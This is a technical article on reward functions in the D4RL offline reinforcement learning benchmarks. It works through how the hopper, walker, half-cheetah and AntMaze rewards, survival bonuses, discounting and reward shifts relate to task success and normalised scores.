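# Reward Functions in Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: How Well They Track Task Success and What Better-Shaped Rewards Change

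## Offline reinforcement learning and the role of rewards in its benchmarks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions. A person writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each moment of the agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm looks for behaviour with a high total reward. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the reward function defines what the agent should do, and the algorithm determines how to do it.

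Ordinarily, a reinforcement learning agent learns online, by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the agent on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, and the agent does not act until training has finished. The standard test suite for offline methods is D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks that researchers at UC Berkeley and Google released in 2020. Each task has a handwritten reward function. Researchers use it both to label the training data and to score the trained agents, and it can be good for one purpose but bad for the other.

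### States, actions, rewards and policies

The hopper, one of D4RL's simulated robots, is a simple example for explaining the vocabulary. It moves in two dimensions and has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, connected by three hinges. Its task is to hop forward, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Hopper*.

The *state* is the situation the agent faces. For the hopper it consists of 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, the rates at which these five values are changing, and the hopper's horizontal speed. It omits the hopper's horizontal position by default. An *action* is three numbers between −1 and 1, one for the torque at each joint, and the agent chooses a new action every 0.008 seconds of simulated time. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and the reward function returns a number, the *reward*, which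 is higher when the hopper moves forward fast and stays upright and slightly lower when it uses large torques.

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, but stops early if the hopper falls. An ending caused by the agent's own behaviour is a *termination*, as distinct from a time limit. A hopper that falls at step 200 misses any reward it could have earned in the other 800 steps.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In practice it is usually a neural network that takes in the 11 numbers and puts out three torques, or a probability distribution over them. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of it, in which a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead:

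return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1 per cent. Training a hopper this way effectively optimises for reward over the next second or two.

Many algorithms do not search for a policy directly. They first learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. An accurate Q makes acting easy, since the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the oldest method of this kind, repeatedly moves its estimate towards a target:

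target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. For the hopper, the value of pushing off now is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best action it could take next.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline dataset is a list of transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* that produced the actions may be a person, a hand-written controller or a half-trained agent, and the learner often has no information about it beyond the data. Learning from existing data avoids the risks of trial and error. Farama Foundation's *Announcing Minari* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would have to make its mistakes among pedestrians if it learned online. Records of human driving already exist, so the car could learn from those instead.

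The maximum in the Q-learning target causes the difficulty. Suppose the recorded hopper applied only gentle torques at a certain point in mid-air. The network that represents Q will still produce a value for a violent torque in that state, and since no data constrain this value, it may be much too high. Taking the maximum favours such overestimates. The inflated value then enters the target for the previous step and spreads backwards through the whole hop. An online agent would try the violent torque, fall over and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't correct the error this way because it can't try the action.

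Strong online algorithms can fail badly when trained only on recorded data. In *D4RL*, the paper that introduced the suite, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) trained one such algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on hopper data recorded from a half-trained policy. It scored 0.8 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, while simple imitation of the same data scored 29.0. Later algorithms have not eliminated the problem. In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) show value estimates exploding for a method designed for offline use, on a dataset of human demonstrations with a robot hand.

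The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means giving low value to actions and states the data do not cover. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes this as optimising a lower bound on performance that penalises actions leading out of the data. Some algorithms do this by keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy. Others learn a value function designed to underestimate, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) explains. In both cases, the coverage of the data shapes the agent along with the reward, which makes it harder to judge a reward by what an offline agent learns from it.

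Five methods recur in experiments on D4RL:

- Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions and uses no reward.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the dataset.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns its value function without ever evaluating an action from outside the dataset.
- TD3+BC takes TD3, an online algorithm, and adds a behaviour-cloning term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions.
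- ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) trains the policy against a critic that looks for unfavourable estimates of its value consistent with the data.

CQL shows how pessimism enters the mathematics. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity it minimises as

½ · average of (Q − target)² + α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

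The first term is the ordinary learning error. The second is the penalty, and α sets its strength. If α is zero, nothing lowers the estimated value of the violent torque, and if α is very large, the agent does little more than copy the actions in the dataset.

### The D4RL suite

A D4RL task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for testing. Fu and colleagues assembled seven families of tasks. The locomotion family contains a hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah", all simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. In Maze2D a ball must reach a goal in a maze, and AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot. In Adroit a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. In Franka Kitchen a robot arm handles household objects such as a microwave and a kettle. The remaining families are Flow, which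 covers traffic control, and CARLA, which covers driving.

The name of a dataset describes where its behaviour came from. For locomotion:

- *random* data come from a policy with random initial weights;
- *medium* data come from a policy whose training the researchers stopped early;
- *medium-replay* data hold everything the agent recorded on its way to the medium level, including its early failures;
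- *medium-expert* data mix medium and expert behaviour in equal parts;
- *expert* data come from a fully trained policy.

Adroit has its own *expert* datasets, along with *human* and *cloned* ones. The *human* datasets contain only 25 demonstrations per task, or 5,000 steps for the pen task. To make the *cloned* datasets, Fu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, ran it, and mixed the resulting data in equal parts with the demonstrations. In AntMaze's *diverse* datasets, the ant travels from random starting points to random goals. In the *play* datasets, it travels between hand-picked locations that need not include the goal used in the test. The data may not include a journey that covers the whole test route, so the agent has to join parts of several journeys, which Fu and colleagues call stitching.

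Testing in a simulator may seem to depart from the offline idea, and Fu and colleagues present it as a compromise. A new policy will take actions that the dataset does not contain, so we cannot determine from the dataset alone how well it would perform. A test on a physical robot would measure this, but other laboratories could not easily repeat it. Statistical methods for estimating a policy's performance from old records were not reliable enough. In a 2017 competition on placing online advertisements, which Fu and colleagues cite, the estimates were so noisy that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, despite an enormous dataset. A simulator measures performance accurately and repeatably, in units of its own reward function.

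D4RL no longer receives updates. Its README, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, directs users to Minari, a library of offline datasets, and Gymnasium-Robotics, a library of environments. The Farama Foundation, the nonprofit behind both, moved the maze, hand and kitchen environments to Gymnasium-Robotics in January 2023, and its *Release Notes* state that the new configurations are not identical to the old ones. The datasets in Minari are also reproductions, and the Farama Foundation's *D4RL* page there says that not all of them match the originals. The locomotion robots are in the general library Gymnasium. Gymnasium 1.0 introduced their fifth version, which corrects the reward bonus for staying upright.

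Researchers have not fully followed the maintainers. Kim and Oh still reported results on D4RL in 2026, as did Qiao and colleagues. Kim and Oh used the old versions of the datasets, v2 for locomotion and v0 for Adroit and AntMaze. Much of the published evidence therefore still relies on the rewards in the original release.

### The normalised score

Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so D4RL converts them to a common scale:

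normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random)

"Score" is the average undiscounted return of the policy under test, "random" is that of an agent acting at random, and "expert" is that of a reference expert. For the hopper, the random return is −20.27 and the expert return is 3234.3. Fu and colleagues trained a policy by behaviour cloning on the hopper's medium dataset. It earned an average return of 923.5, which gives a normalised score of 100 × (923.5 + 20.27) / (3234.3 + 20.27), or 29.0.

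Every term in the formula comes from the benchmark reward. Normalising shifts and rescales the scores, but it cannot correct anything that the reward measures badly. A policy that scores above 100, which is common on the hopper, collected more reward than the reference expert but does not necessarily hop better.

The meaning of a score of 100 also varies between task families. In locomotion, it is the score of an expert agent trained online with SAC, and in Adroit, that of a policy trained on human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning. For AntMaze and Franka Kitchen, Fu and colleagues used an estimate of the highest possible score. AntMaze's reference values are 0 and 1, so its normalised score is the percentage of test episodes in which the ant reaches the goal. A 60 on AntMaze and a 60 on the hopper therefore measure different things, and their average has no clear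 interpretation.

Kim and Oh give scores for four of the five methods on every grade of hopper data. They took some of the scores from earlier papers and reproduced others, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

| Hopper dataset | Behaviour cloning | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 3.7 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| medium | 54.1 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 66.2 |
| medium-replay | 16.6 | 60.9 | 88.7 | 94.7 |
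| medium-expert | 53.9 | 98.0 | 105.6 | 91.5 |
| expert | 107.7 | 107.8 | 96.5 | 109.4 |

Behaviour cloning does far worse than the other methods on the two mixed datasets, medium-replay and medium-expert, where it copies good and bad hops alike. On expert data, a reward can add little. The gap on medium-replay cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because the other three methods also differ from cloning in their pessimism. The medium row also shows how much the dataset version matters. Cloning scores 54.1 there, against 29.0 in the original paper. Between the two results, the maintainers issued new locomotion datasets that, in the README's words, "fixed Hopper's performance".

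### Task metric, benchmark reward and training reward

Three quantities are easy to confuse in these experiments, because on an unmodified benchmark they all seem to concern the same thing.

The *task metric* is a measure of success defined independently of any reward, such as whether the ant reached the goal, whether the door is open, or how far the hopper travelled. The *benchmark reward* is the function that ships with the task, and its sum over an episode is used to compute the normalised score. The *training reward* is the set of labels the agent learns from. By default, these labels are the benchmark reward's outputs, stored in the dataset. A researcher can replace them before training, which is called relabelling, but the simulator still scores the agent with the original function.

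The hopper task shows how a benchmark reward can differ from a task metric. Li and colleagues describe the goal as moving forward as fast as possible without falling. That description leaves open how to weigh speed against safety, but a reward function has to fix the trade-off. A return of 923.5 could belong to a hopper that moved slowly for most of the eight seconds or to one that moved quickly and soon fell. Distance travelled would help to tell them apart, but the normalised score does not use it, even though the simulator reports the hopper's position alongside the reward.

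The training signal can also differ from the benchmark's measure even when the reward labels are unchanged. Agents usually train on discounted return, but D4RL scores them on undiscounted return. Kim and Oh set γ to 0.99 for locomotion and AntMaze but to 0.90 for Adroit, where a reward 50 steps away then counts for about half of one per cent of its full value. The scale of the rewards also affects training. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the ranking of policies, or the normalised score once the reference values are rescaled. In the CQL formula above, however, it makes the squared error a hundred times larger and the penalty only ten times larger. This has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so the agent becomes less pessimistic.

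AntMaze gives a single point for reaching the goal, which is close to ideal as a measure of success but leaves nearly every step in the data with a reward of zero. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that agents trained on plainly wrong reward labels can still score well, so a high score is weak evidence that the training reward was good.

This raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the benchmark reward ranks behaviour in the same order as task success. This can be tested without training an agent, by computing the return and the task metric for a range of policies and checking whether the two orderings agree. The second is whether the benchmark reward is a good signal to learn from. Testing this requires training agents on the benchmark reward and on alternatives, with the same data and algorithm, and comparing the results by a task metric. The normalised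 score is unsuitable for this comparison because it is calculated from the benchmark reward, which the alternatives are meant to replace.

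## The locomotion rewards: speed, staying upright and effort

In D4RL's hopper, walker and half-cheetah tasks, each reward is a sum of two or three simple terms, so we can calculate which mixtures of speed, balance and effort produce the same return. These calculations largely show whether the reward ranks behaviour in the same order as task success.

### The three formulas

The Farama Foundation documents the hopper's reward for one step as

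reward = 1 (if healthy) + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The forward speed is the distance the torso moved during the step, in metres, divided by the step's length of 0.008 seconds. The hopper is healthy while its torso, which starts at a height of about 1.25 metres, stays above 0.7 metres and tilts less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, in either direction. A looser condition requires the remaining state values to stay between −100 and 100. The episode ends when the hopper breaks any of these limits.

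The two-legged walker has the same formula with wider limits, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page gives a different reward, with no bonus for staying healthy and a much larger weight on effort:

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

The half-cheetah's episode always runs for 1,000 steps, whatever the robot does. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the episode covers 50 seconds of simulated time, compared with the hopper's eight. The last two rows of the table are D4RL's reference returns, as Kim and Oh list them.

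| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per healthy step | 1 | 1 | none |
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on squared torques | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Number of motors | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Length of a step | 0.008 s | 0.008 s | 0.05 s |
| Permitted torso height | above 0.7 m | 0.8 to 2.0 m | any |
| Permitted tilt | ±0.2 rad | ±1 rad | any |
| Random return | −20.27 | 1.63 | −280.18 |
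| Expert return | 3234.3 | 4592.3 | 12135.0 |

The documentation describes version 5 of these environments, but the D4RL data are older. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies D4RL's environments as version 2, which dates from 2018. The "v2" at the end of many dataset names refers to a later release of the data, as the Farama Foundation's copy of the D4RL README explains, and not to the version of the simulator.

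The reward formulas seem to have been stable. Gym's older documentation has the same three terms for the walker, and *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rewards for the hopper and half-cheetah in version 3. The physics has changed more. In versions 2 to 4, the walker's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot only 0.9, so the right foot slid more easily. Version 5 sets both to 1.9. The software that connects Python to the physics engine has also changed, and the developers of the robot-learning library robomimic suspect that this explains why a few of their half-cheetah scores differ from published ones. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL's creators did not store the generation settings with the data, so the data cannot be regenerated exactly.

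### What a return adds up to

The speed term has a convenient property. Summed over an episode, it equals the total distance travelled divided by the length of a step. Since 1/0.008 is 125, the undiscounted return of a hopper or walker is

return = steps survived + 125 × metres travelled − effort

and for the half-cheetah, whose step is longer, it is

return = 20 × metres travelled − effort

For the hopper and walker, moving forward one metre therefore earns the same reward as staying upright for 125 steps, or one second. A hopper moving at 1 metre per second earns as much for its speed as for staying upright.

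We can use these formulas to convert the reference returns into distances and speeds. If the hopper expert stayed up for the full 1,000 steps, it earned 1,000 of its 3,234 points for survival and about 2,234 for travel, which corresponds to 17.9 metres at 2.2 metres per second. Under the same assumption, the walker expert would have covered 28.7 metres at 3.6 metres per second. An episode contains at most 1,000 survival bonuses, so they account for no more than 31 per cent of the hopper expert's return and 22 per cent of the walker's. The half-cheetah expert, which receives no survival bonus, ran between 607 and 637 metres, depending on how much torque it used.

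The effort penalty has little effect on the scores of two of the three robots, the hopper and the walker. A hopper that ran all three motors at full torque for a whole episode would lose 3 points, as much as it gains from 2.4 centimetres of travel. On the normalised scale, the loss is less than a tenth of a point. The walker can lose at most 6 points. The penalty is presumably meant to discourage violent control, but at this weight it can only change the ranking of policies that otherwise score almost the same.

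On the half-cheetah the same term can subtract up to 600 points, equivalent to 30 metres and nearly five normalised points, which is enough to determine which of two gaits of similar speed gets the higher return. It also accounts for most of the random policy's negative return. Torques drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have an average square of one third, so the penalty for six motors averages 0.2 points per step, or 200 per episode. The other 80 points correspond to drifting four metres backwards. A half-cheetah that does nothing has a return of zero and a normalised score of 2.3, slightly better than random.

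Distance travelled is one natural measure of success at these tasks. Among hoppers that stay up for the whole episode, it gives the same ranking as the benchmark reward, except where the distances differ by less than 2.4 centimetres. For the half-cheetah, the two rankings can disagree only when the distances differ by less than 30 metres, and an expert covers about 600 metres. The serious disagreements come from falls, because two hoppers can differ by almost 1,000 points in survival bonus, and the one with the smaller bonus must travel 8 metres farther to make up the difference.

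Hoppers that behave differently can earn the same return. robomimic's developers trained TD3+BC on the hopper's medium dataset and report an average return of 1,965, or 61.0 on the normalised scale. A hopper that stayed upright to the end would earn that return by travelling 7.7 metres. So would one that moved at the expert's pace and fell after about 608 steps, having travelled 10.9 metres.

### A constant reward when the agent can end the episode

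The survival bonus is a constant that the hopper receives at every step. To see what such a constant does, add c to the reward of each step in an episode of T steps. The discounted return grows by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant reward per step raises every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Giving the half-cheetah a bonus of 1 per step, for example, would raise every undiscounted return by 1,000 without changing the best behaviour. The constant matters only when the agent's behaviour determines the episode length, in which case a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

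For a bonus of c = 1, the formula gives:

| Episode ends after | Total bonus, undiscounted | Total bonus, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 50 | 39.5 |
| 200 steps | 200 | 86.6 |
| 500 steps | 500 | 99.3 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100.0 |

A late fall affects the two columns very differently. A hopper that falls at step 500 loses 500 points of undiscounted bonus, or about 15 points of normalised score, but only 0.7 points of discounted bonus measured from the start of the episode. Training can still teach the hopper to avoid the fall, because the value function estimates future reward from every state along the way. A hopper about to tip over has one or two bonuses left, while a stable one has future bonuses with a discounted total of up to 100.

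Adding a negative constant to the reward can make falling the best option. For example, if the hopper's reward were reduced by 2 at every step, a hopper standing still would lose 1 point per step, and one moving at half a metre per second would lose half a point. Both would score higher by falling over at once. The expert, which moves at 2.2 metres per second, would still gain by carrying on.

This analysis assumes that the training code distinguishes falls from time limits. D4RL's datasets have one flag for episodes that ended because of conditions such as falling and another for episodes that reached their maximum length. Younis and colleagues keep this separation in Minari because treating a time limit as a true ending biases the value estimates. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, this mistake removes 100 points of future survival bonus from the value of a hopper that is still hopping at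 step 1,000. It would also make a constant reward affect the half-cheetah's value estimates, even though nothing the half-cheetah does can end its episode.

### Standing still

A hopper that balances on the spot for all 1,000 steps has a return of about 1,000. Its normalised score is

100 × (1000 + 20.27) / (3234.3 + 20.27) = 31.3

The same behaviour gives the walker 21.7. Neither robot has gone anywhere, yet the hopper seems to be almost a third of the way from random to expert performance.

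D4RL's random return for the hopper, −20.27, looks strange because a hopper that collects 1 point per step can only have a negative return if it moves backwards at more than 1 metre per second on average. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of 18.8 for version 4 of the hopper, while its values for the other two robots are close to D4RL's. The discrepancy makes little difference here, since standing still would score 30.5 with 18.8 as the zero point.

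Several of the original D4RL results fall close to this level. On the first release of the hopper medium data, where behaviour cloning averaged 923.5, Fu and colleagues reported 990.4 and 1,044.0 for two variants of an offline method called BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic). A motionless hopper would have scored between the two variants. These scores don't show that any of the trained hoppers stood still. The cloned policy must have fallen or moved backwards in at least some episodes, because a hopper that stays up for the full episode without drifting backwards scores at least 997.

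Standing still can also earn a higher return than moving forward. A hopper that runs at the expert's pace and falls at step 300 covers 5.4 metres and earns a return of 970, less than the motionless hopper's 1,000. Discounting reverses the order. With γ = 0.99, the running hopper's return is about 308 and the motionless one's is 100. An agent trained on the discounted return would therefore prefer the run but get a lower score under D4RL's undiscounted measure, even though both use the same reward function.

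Standing still can be a local optimum, meaning that any small change in the agent's behaviour lowers its total reward. Early in training, an agent that moves forward unsteadily at half a metre per second earns 1.5 points per step. It has to stay up for 667 steps to match the 1,000 points for standing still, and it is likely to fall long before that. With a discount factor of 0.99 it needs only 110 steps, so discounting reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

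Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) encountered this problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method randomly changes the parameters of a linear policy and moves them in the directions that raised its return. They found that survival bonuses could lead to policies that stood still for the full thousand steps. They therefore subtracted the bonus from the training reward on tasks including the hopper and the walker, but kept the standard reward for evaluation.

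The bonus may be worth keeping in training. Without it, a hopper that drifts backwards scores higher by falling early, and one that cannot yet move forward gets no reward for balancing. The bonus is less necessary once the hopper can move forward, because a fall then loses the speed reward for every remaining step, which is more than 2 points per step at the expert's pace.

The trap matters less in offline learning, where the agent does not have to discover how to move. The medium and expert datasets come from policies that had already learned to move. The bonus still affects scores, however, because the simulator adds it regardless of what data the agent trained on.

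### The correction in version 5

Before version 5, the hopper and walker received the healthy bonus on every step, even when they were unhealthy. The Farama Foundation lists this as a bug, and the robots now receive the bonus only while healthy.

Under the default rules, the correction can lower a hopper's return by at most 1 point, or about 0.03 on D4RL's normalised scale. The first unhealthy step ends the episode, so the old data contain one slightly inflated reward per fall and none in episodes that reach the time limit. This error is too small to be a reason to distrust published scores.

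The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports faster learning after the change. This is possible, because the last bonus matters more early in training. For a hopper that falls after 20 steps, it is 5 per cent of the total bonus, and the agent receives it for the action that made it fall. Still, the old version encouraged staying upright overall, since that earned far more than one last bonus.

If a researcher switched termination off, an unconditional bonus would let a hopper fall over, lie on the ground and still collect the same 1,000 points as one that had balanced for the whole episode.

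### Posture and gait

None of the three formulas describes a way of moving. The hopper is supposed to hop, but its reward depends only on where the torso goes. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper*, a version of the same task, has separate rewards for moving forward, jumping high and effort, and the standard hopper corresponds to a weight of zero on jumping high. The hopper keeps a recognisable posture because the termination rule allows the torso only 11 degrees of tilt.

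The half-cheetah has no such rule, so it can lie on its back without penalty. Alex Irpan's essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) describes a half-cheetah that learned to propel itself forward in that position. In his account, the agent first found that falling forward was better than standing, then learned to flip over, and by then found it easier to move along on its back than to get up and run. He presented this as a local optimum under a good reward. The formula supports that reading as long as sliding is slower than running, because the slider then earns less reward than a runner would, and the fault lies in the search. If an agent learned to slide faster than others run, it would earn the highest reward, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether the task requires running.

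An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how high a hopper can score when it no longer trains on speed. They first trained it on the standard reward, where it achieved an average return of 3,689, and then continued training with only its torso height as the reward. Its average height rose only from 1.44 to 1.49, and its return on the standard reward fell to 2,224, which is still a score of 69 on D4RL's scale. The height totals imply that the hopper stayed up for practically the whole episode both before and after the change. After the change, it therefore received about 1,000 points for survival and travelled about 9.8 metres, compared with 21.5 before.

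The formula for a constant reward explains part of this result. A hopper's height varies little while it is upright, so a height reward is close to a constant of about 1.4 per step. When episodes can end early, such a reward mainly encourages survival, and the forward movement learned in the first round of training did not conflict with survival. The experiment therefore does not show that a height reward would teach an untrained hopper to move forward.

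The weight on speed can also give a less safe robot the higher return. Younis and colleagues trained new agents for Minari on all of Gymnasium's MuJoCo robots, including a four-legged ant whose reward has the same three ingredients as the hopper's. Their expert ant "gallops fast but sometimes falls", while the medium one walks quickly and stably. The expert ant earns the higher return, but someone who wanted a reliable robot might well choose the medium one.

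The reward for speed does not level off either. The new half-cheetah and walker experts have returns 1.34 and 1.49 times those of D4RL's reference experts. The walker's return is about 6,840 points, of which the survival bonus can contribute at most 15 per cent. The bonus therefore matters less in comparisons between the best agents as they become faster.

### The same robot in two test suites

If a hopper score measured a general ability to learn hopping, an algorithm that scored well on one hopper task should also score well on another. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested this with online algorithms in *Can we hop in general?* They compared three versions of the task: Gym's hopper, Gym's hopper with termination switched off, and the hopper in the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of tasks that uses the same physics engine.

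Three of the four algorithms learn from rewards. One is SAC, which trained D4RL's locomotion experts. The other two, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) and ALM (aligned latent models), learn a model of how the robot moves and use it to train the policy. Voelcker and colleagues ran the comparison with 30 random seeds, a large sample for the field, and computed 95 per cent confidence intervals.

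MBPO and ALM, the two model-based methods, matched or beat SAC on Gym's hopper but obtained no reward on the DeepMind hopper, where SAC struggled but learned something. Switching off termination in Gym did not reproduce this pattern. MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM reached about the same returns as before.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), ignores the reward and tries to learn a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. Its creators had shown it learning varied movements on Gym's hopper. On the DeepMind hopper, which has no termination, Voelcker and colleagues found that it mostly learned to strike different poses and hold them. Almost all the behaviours they illustrate became static within the first 50 to 100 steps. A fallen hopper in a distinctive pose is easy to recognise, and without termination it can stay there. Gym's termination rule had therefore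 helped produce the varied movements, which readers might have credited to the algorithm.

The reversal cannot be attributed to the reward function alone, because the two tasks differ in several ways. The DeepMind hopper has an extra joint in its torso, which changes the state and action spaces. Its reward lies between 0 and 1 and is zero once the robot has fallen. The episode then continues to step 1,000, so an agent early in training spends most of its time on the ground, where it earns no reward. The Gym variant without termination isolates one of these differences, but Voelcker and colleagues do not specify whether a fallen hopper kept receiving the survival bonus.

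The choice of algorithms may also have favoured Gym. All four were first published with results on Gym's hopper, and Voelcker and colleagues kept the original settings. They report that MBPO and ALM still failed after moderate tuning, but that TD-MPC2, another model-based method, does well on the DeepMind hopper, so the failure is not common to all model-based methods. The experiment is good evidence against treating a Gym hopper score as a measure of hopping ability. However, it included no offline algorithms and does not show how much of the reversal comes from the reward.

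### Does "run forward" have a task metric of its own?

One can defend these rewards by arguing that they define the task, so there is no separate goal for them to misrepresent. The half-cheetah's documentation defines the goal as running forward as fast as possible, and the return is the distance covered minus a small penalty for effort. Nobody needs a half-cheetah for practical use, and the Farama Foundation describes the robot models as unrealistic designs from around 2012. Voelcker and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an engineer, who needs a working controller for a particular robot, and a researcher, who uses a benchmark to test whether a learning method works well. For the researcher's purpose, a half-cheetah that covers 600 metres on its back has solved the problem as posed.

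The defence is convincing for the half-cheetah, where return and distance almost coincide. It is weaker for the hopper and the walker, whose rewards also include a bonus for staying upright. If the bonus were 2 instead of 1, staying upright for one second would be worth two metres of travel instead of one, and "move forward as fast as possible without falling" would describe that reward equally well.

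Distance travelled and the share of episodes that end in a fall measure performance without depending on the reward weights. They are easy to obtain because version 5 of the environments outputs the robot's position and each reward term separately. They are most useful for agents trained on a rewritten locomotion reward, because the normalised score is still calculated with the original reward.

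## The AntMaze reward: a single point for reaching the goal

AntMaze has the simplest reward in D4RL. A four-legged robot, the ant, must walk through a maze to a goal, and it receives 1 when it arrives and 0 at every other step. The reward has no weights that trade speed against balance, so its sum over an episode is close to a direct measure of success. But it is hard to learn from, and researchers often subtract 1 from every reward or multiply the rewards by a large number before training.

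### The task and its score

The ant has eight joints, each with its own motor, and its state consists of 29 numbers. The original suite has three maze layouts: umaze (a U-shaped corridor), medium and large. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ant earns its point, and the episode ends, when it comes within a set distance of the goal. Otherwise, the episode ends after 700 steps in umaze and 1,000 in the larger mazes.

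The score is therefore the success rate, so an ant that reaches the goal in 600 steps scores as much as one that takes 300. This is reasonable if the task is only to reach the goal.

AntMaze scores are noisy. Ni and colleagues point out that the simulator draws each episode's goal at random from a small region and does not show the agent its location. An ant that always walks to the same spot may therefore succeed in one episode and narrowly miss in the next. Even with a fixed goal, chance affects the score because each episode counts only as a success or a failure. For an agent with a true success rate of 60 per cent, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points over 100 episodes and about 11 over 20. Ni and colleagues used 100 episodes per trained agent on AntMaze and 20 on the locomotion tasks.

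### Why the reward is hard to learn from

A sparse reward usually causes two problems. The agent has to find the goal at least once, and it then has to work out which of its earlier actions helped, which is known as credit assignment. Fu and colleagues included AntMaze partly because a fixed dataset removes the first problem and isolates the second.

The data came from a planner that chose waypoints through the maze and a trained policy that walked the ant from one waypoint to the next. Most recorded journeys were headed somewhere other than the test goal. Ni and colleagues report that the recorded behaviour scores 28.8 on the umaze dataset, between 10 and 20 on the medium and large ones, and 1.0 on umaze-diverse. This means that about nine in ten journeys in the large maze have zero reward at every step. Many of them cover useful parts of the route, but those parts get the same zero reward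 as detours.

Q-learning has to carry the single point backwards through the maze, first raising the value of the last step before the goal, then that of the step before it, and so on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a state n steps from the goal has a value of 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.049 at 300. Small errors in the value network therefore matter much more when the ant is far from the goal. An error of 0.01 equals about one step of travel at 10 steps away and about 20 steps at 300 away.

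Discounting can also favour a less reliable ant, as it favoured the hopper that ran and then fell. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 100 steps half the time and otherwise fails, while another always reaches it but takes 500 steps. The first has an expected discounted return of 0.18 and the second 0.0066.

One remedy is a denser reward, such as one with extra points for subgoals along the route. A simpler remedy keeps the single point for reaching the goal and only shifts or rescales the rewards.

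### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Subtracting 1 from the reward gives the ant −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, where it receives 0. IQL's published code makes this change for AntMaze. Ni and colleagues made the same change, following LEQ, an earlier model-based method.

If the ant takes n steps before the step on which it arrives, its discounted return is γⁿ under the original reward. Under the shifted reward it is, by the earlier formula for a constant reward,

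−(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Steps before arrival | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.049 | −95.1 |
| 600 | 0.0024 | −99.8 |
| never arrives | 0 | −100 |

The order is the same in both columns because each shifted return is 100 times the original return, minus 100. The same formula holds for averages over episodes, so the two rewards rank all policies identically, including policies that sometimes fail. The shifted reward therefore still favors the fast but unreliable ant.

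Adding a negative constant to the reward can change the best behaviour when the agent can end the episode, as in the locomotion tasks. It is harmless here because the ant can end the episode only by reaching the goal. If AntMaze also stopped when the ant flipped over, an ant that flipped after 10 steps would have a shifted return of −9.6, much higher than the −95.1 for reaching the goal in 300 steps.

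The shift also makes it more important that the training code handles time limits correctly. Suppose the code treats running out of time as a true ending. A lost ant's shifted value at its last step is then −1, the same as for an ant one step from the goal, when it should be close to −100. Under the original reward, the same mistake does almost no harm, because a lost ant's value is about zero either way.

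### Why the learned policy can still differ

Two rewards that rank policies identically can still produce different agents, because a learning algorithm starts with a particular network, usually one whose outputs are all near zero, and adjusts it rather than comparing all policies directly.

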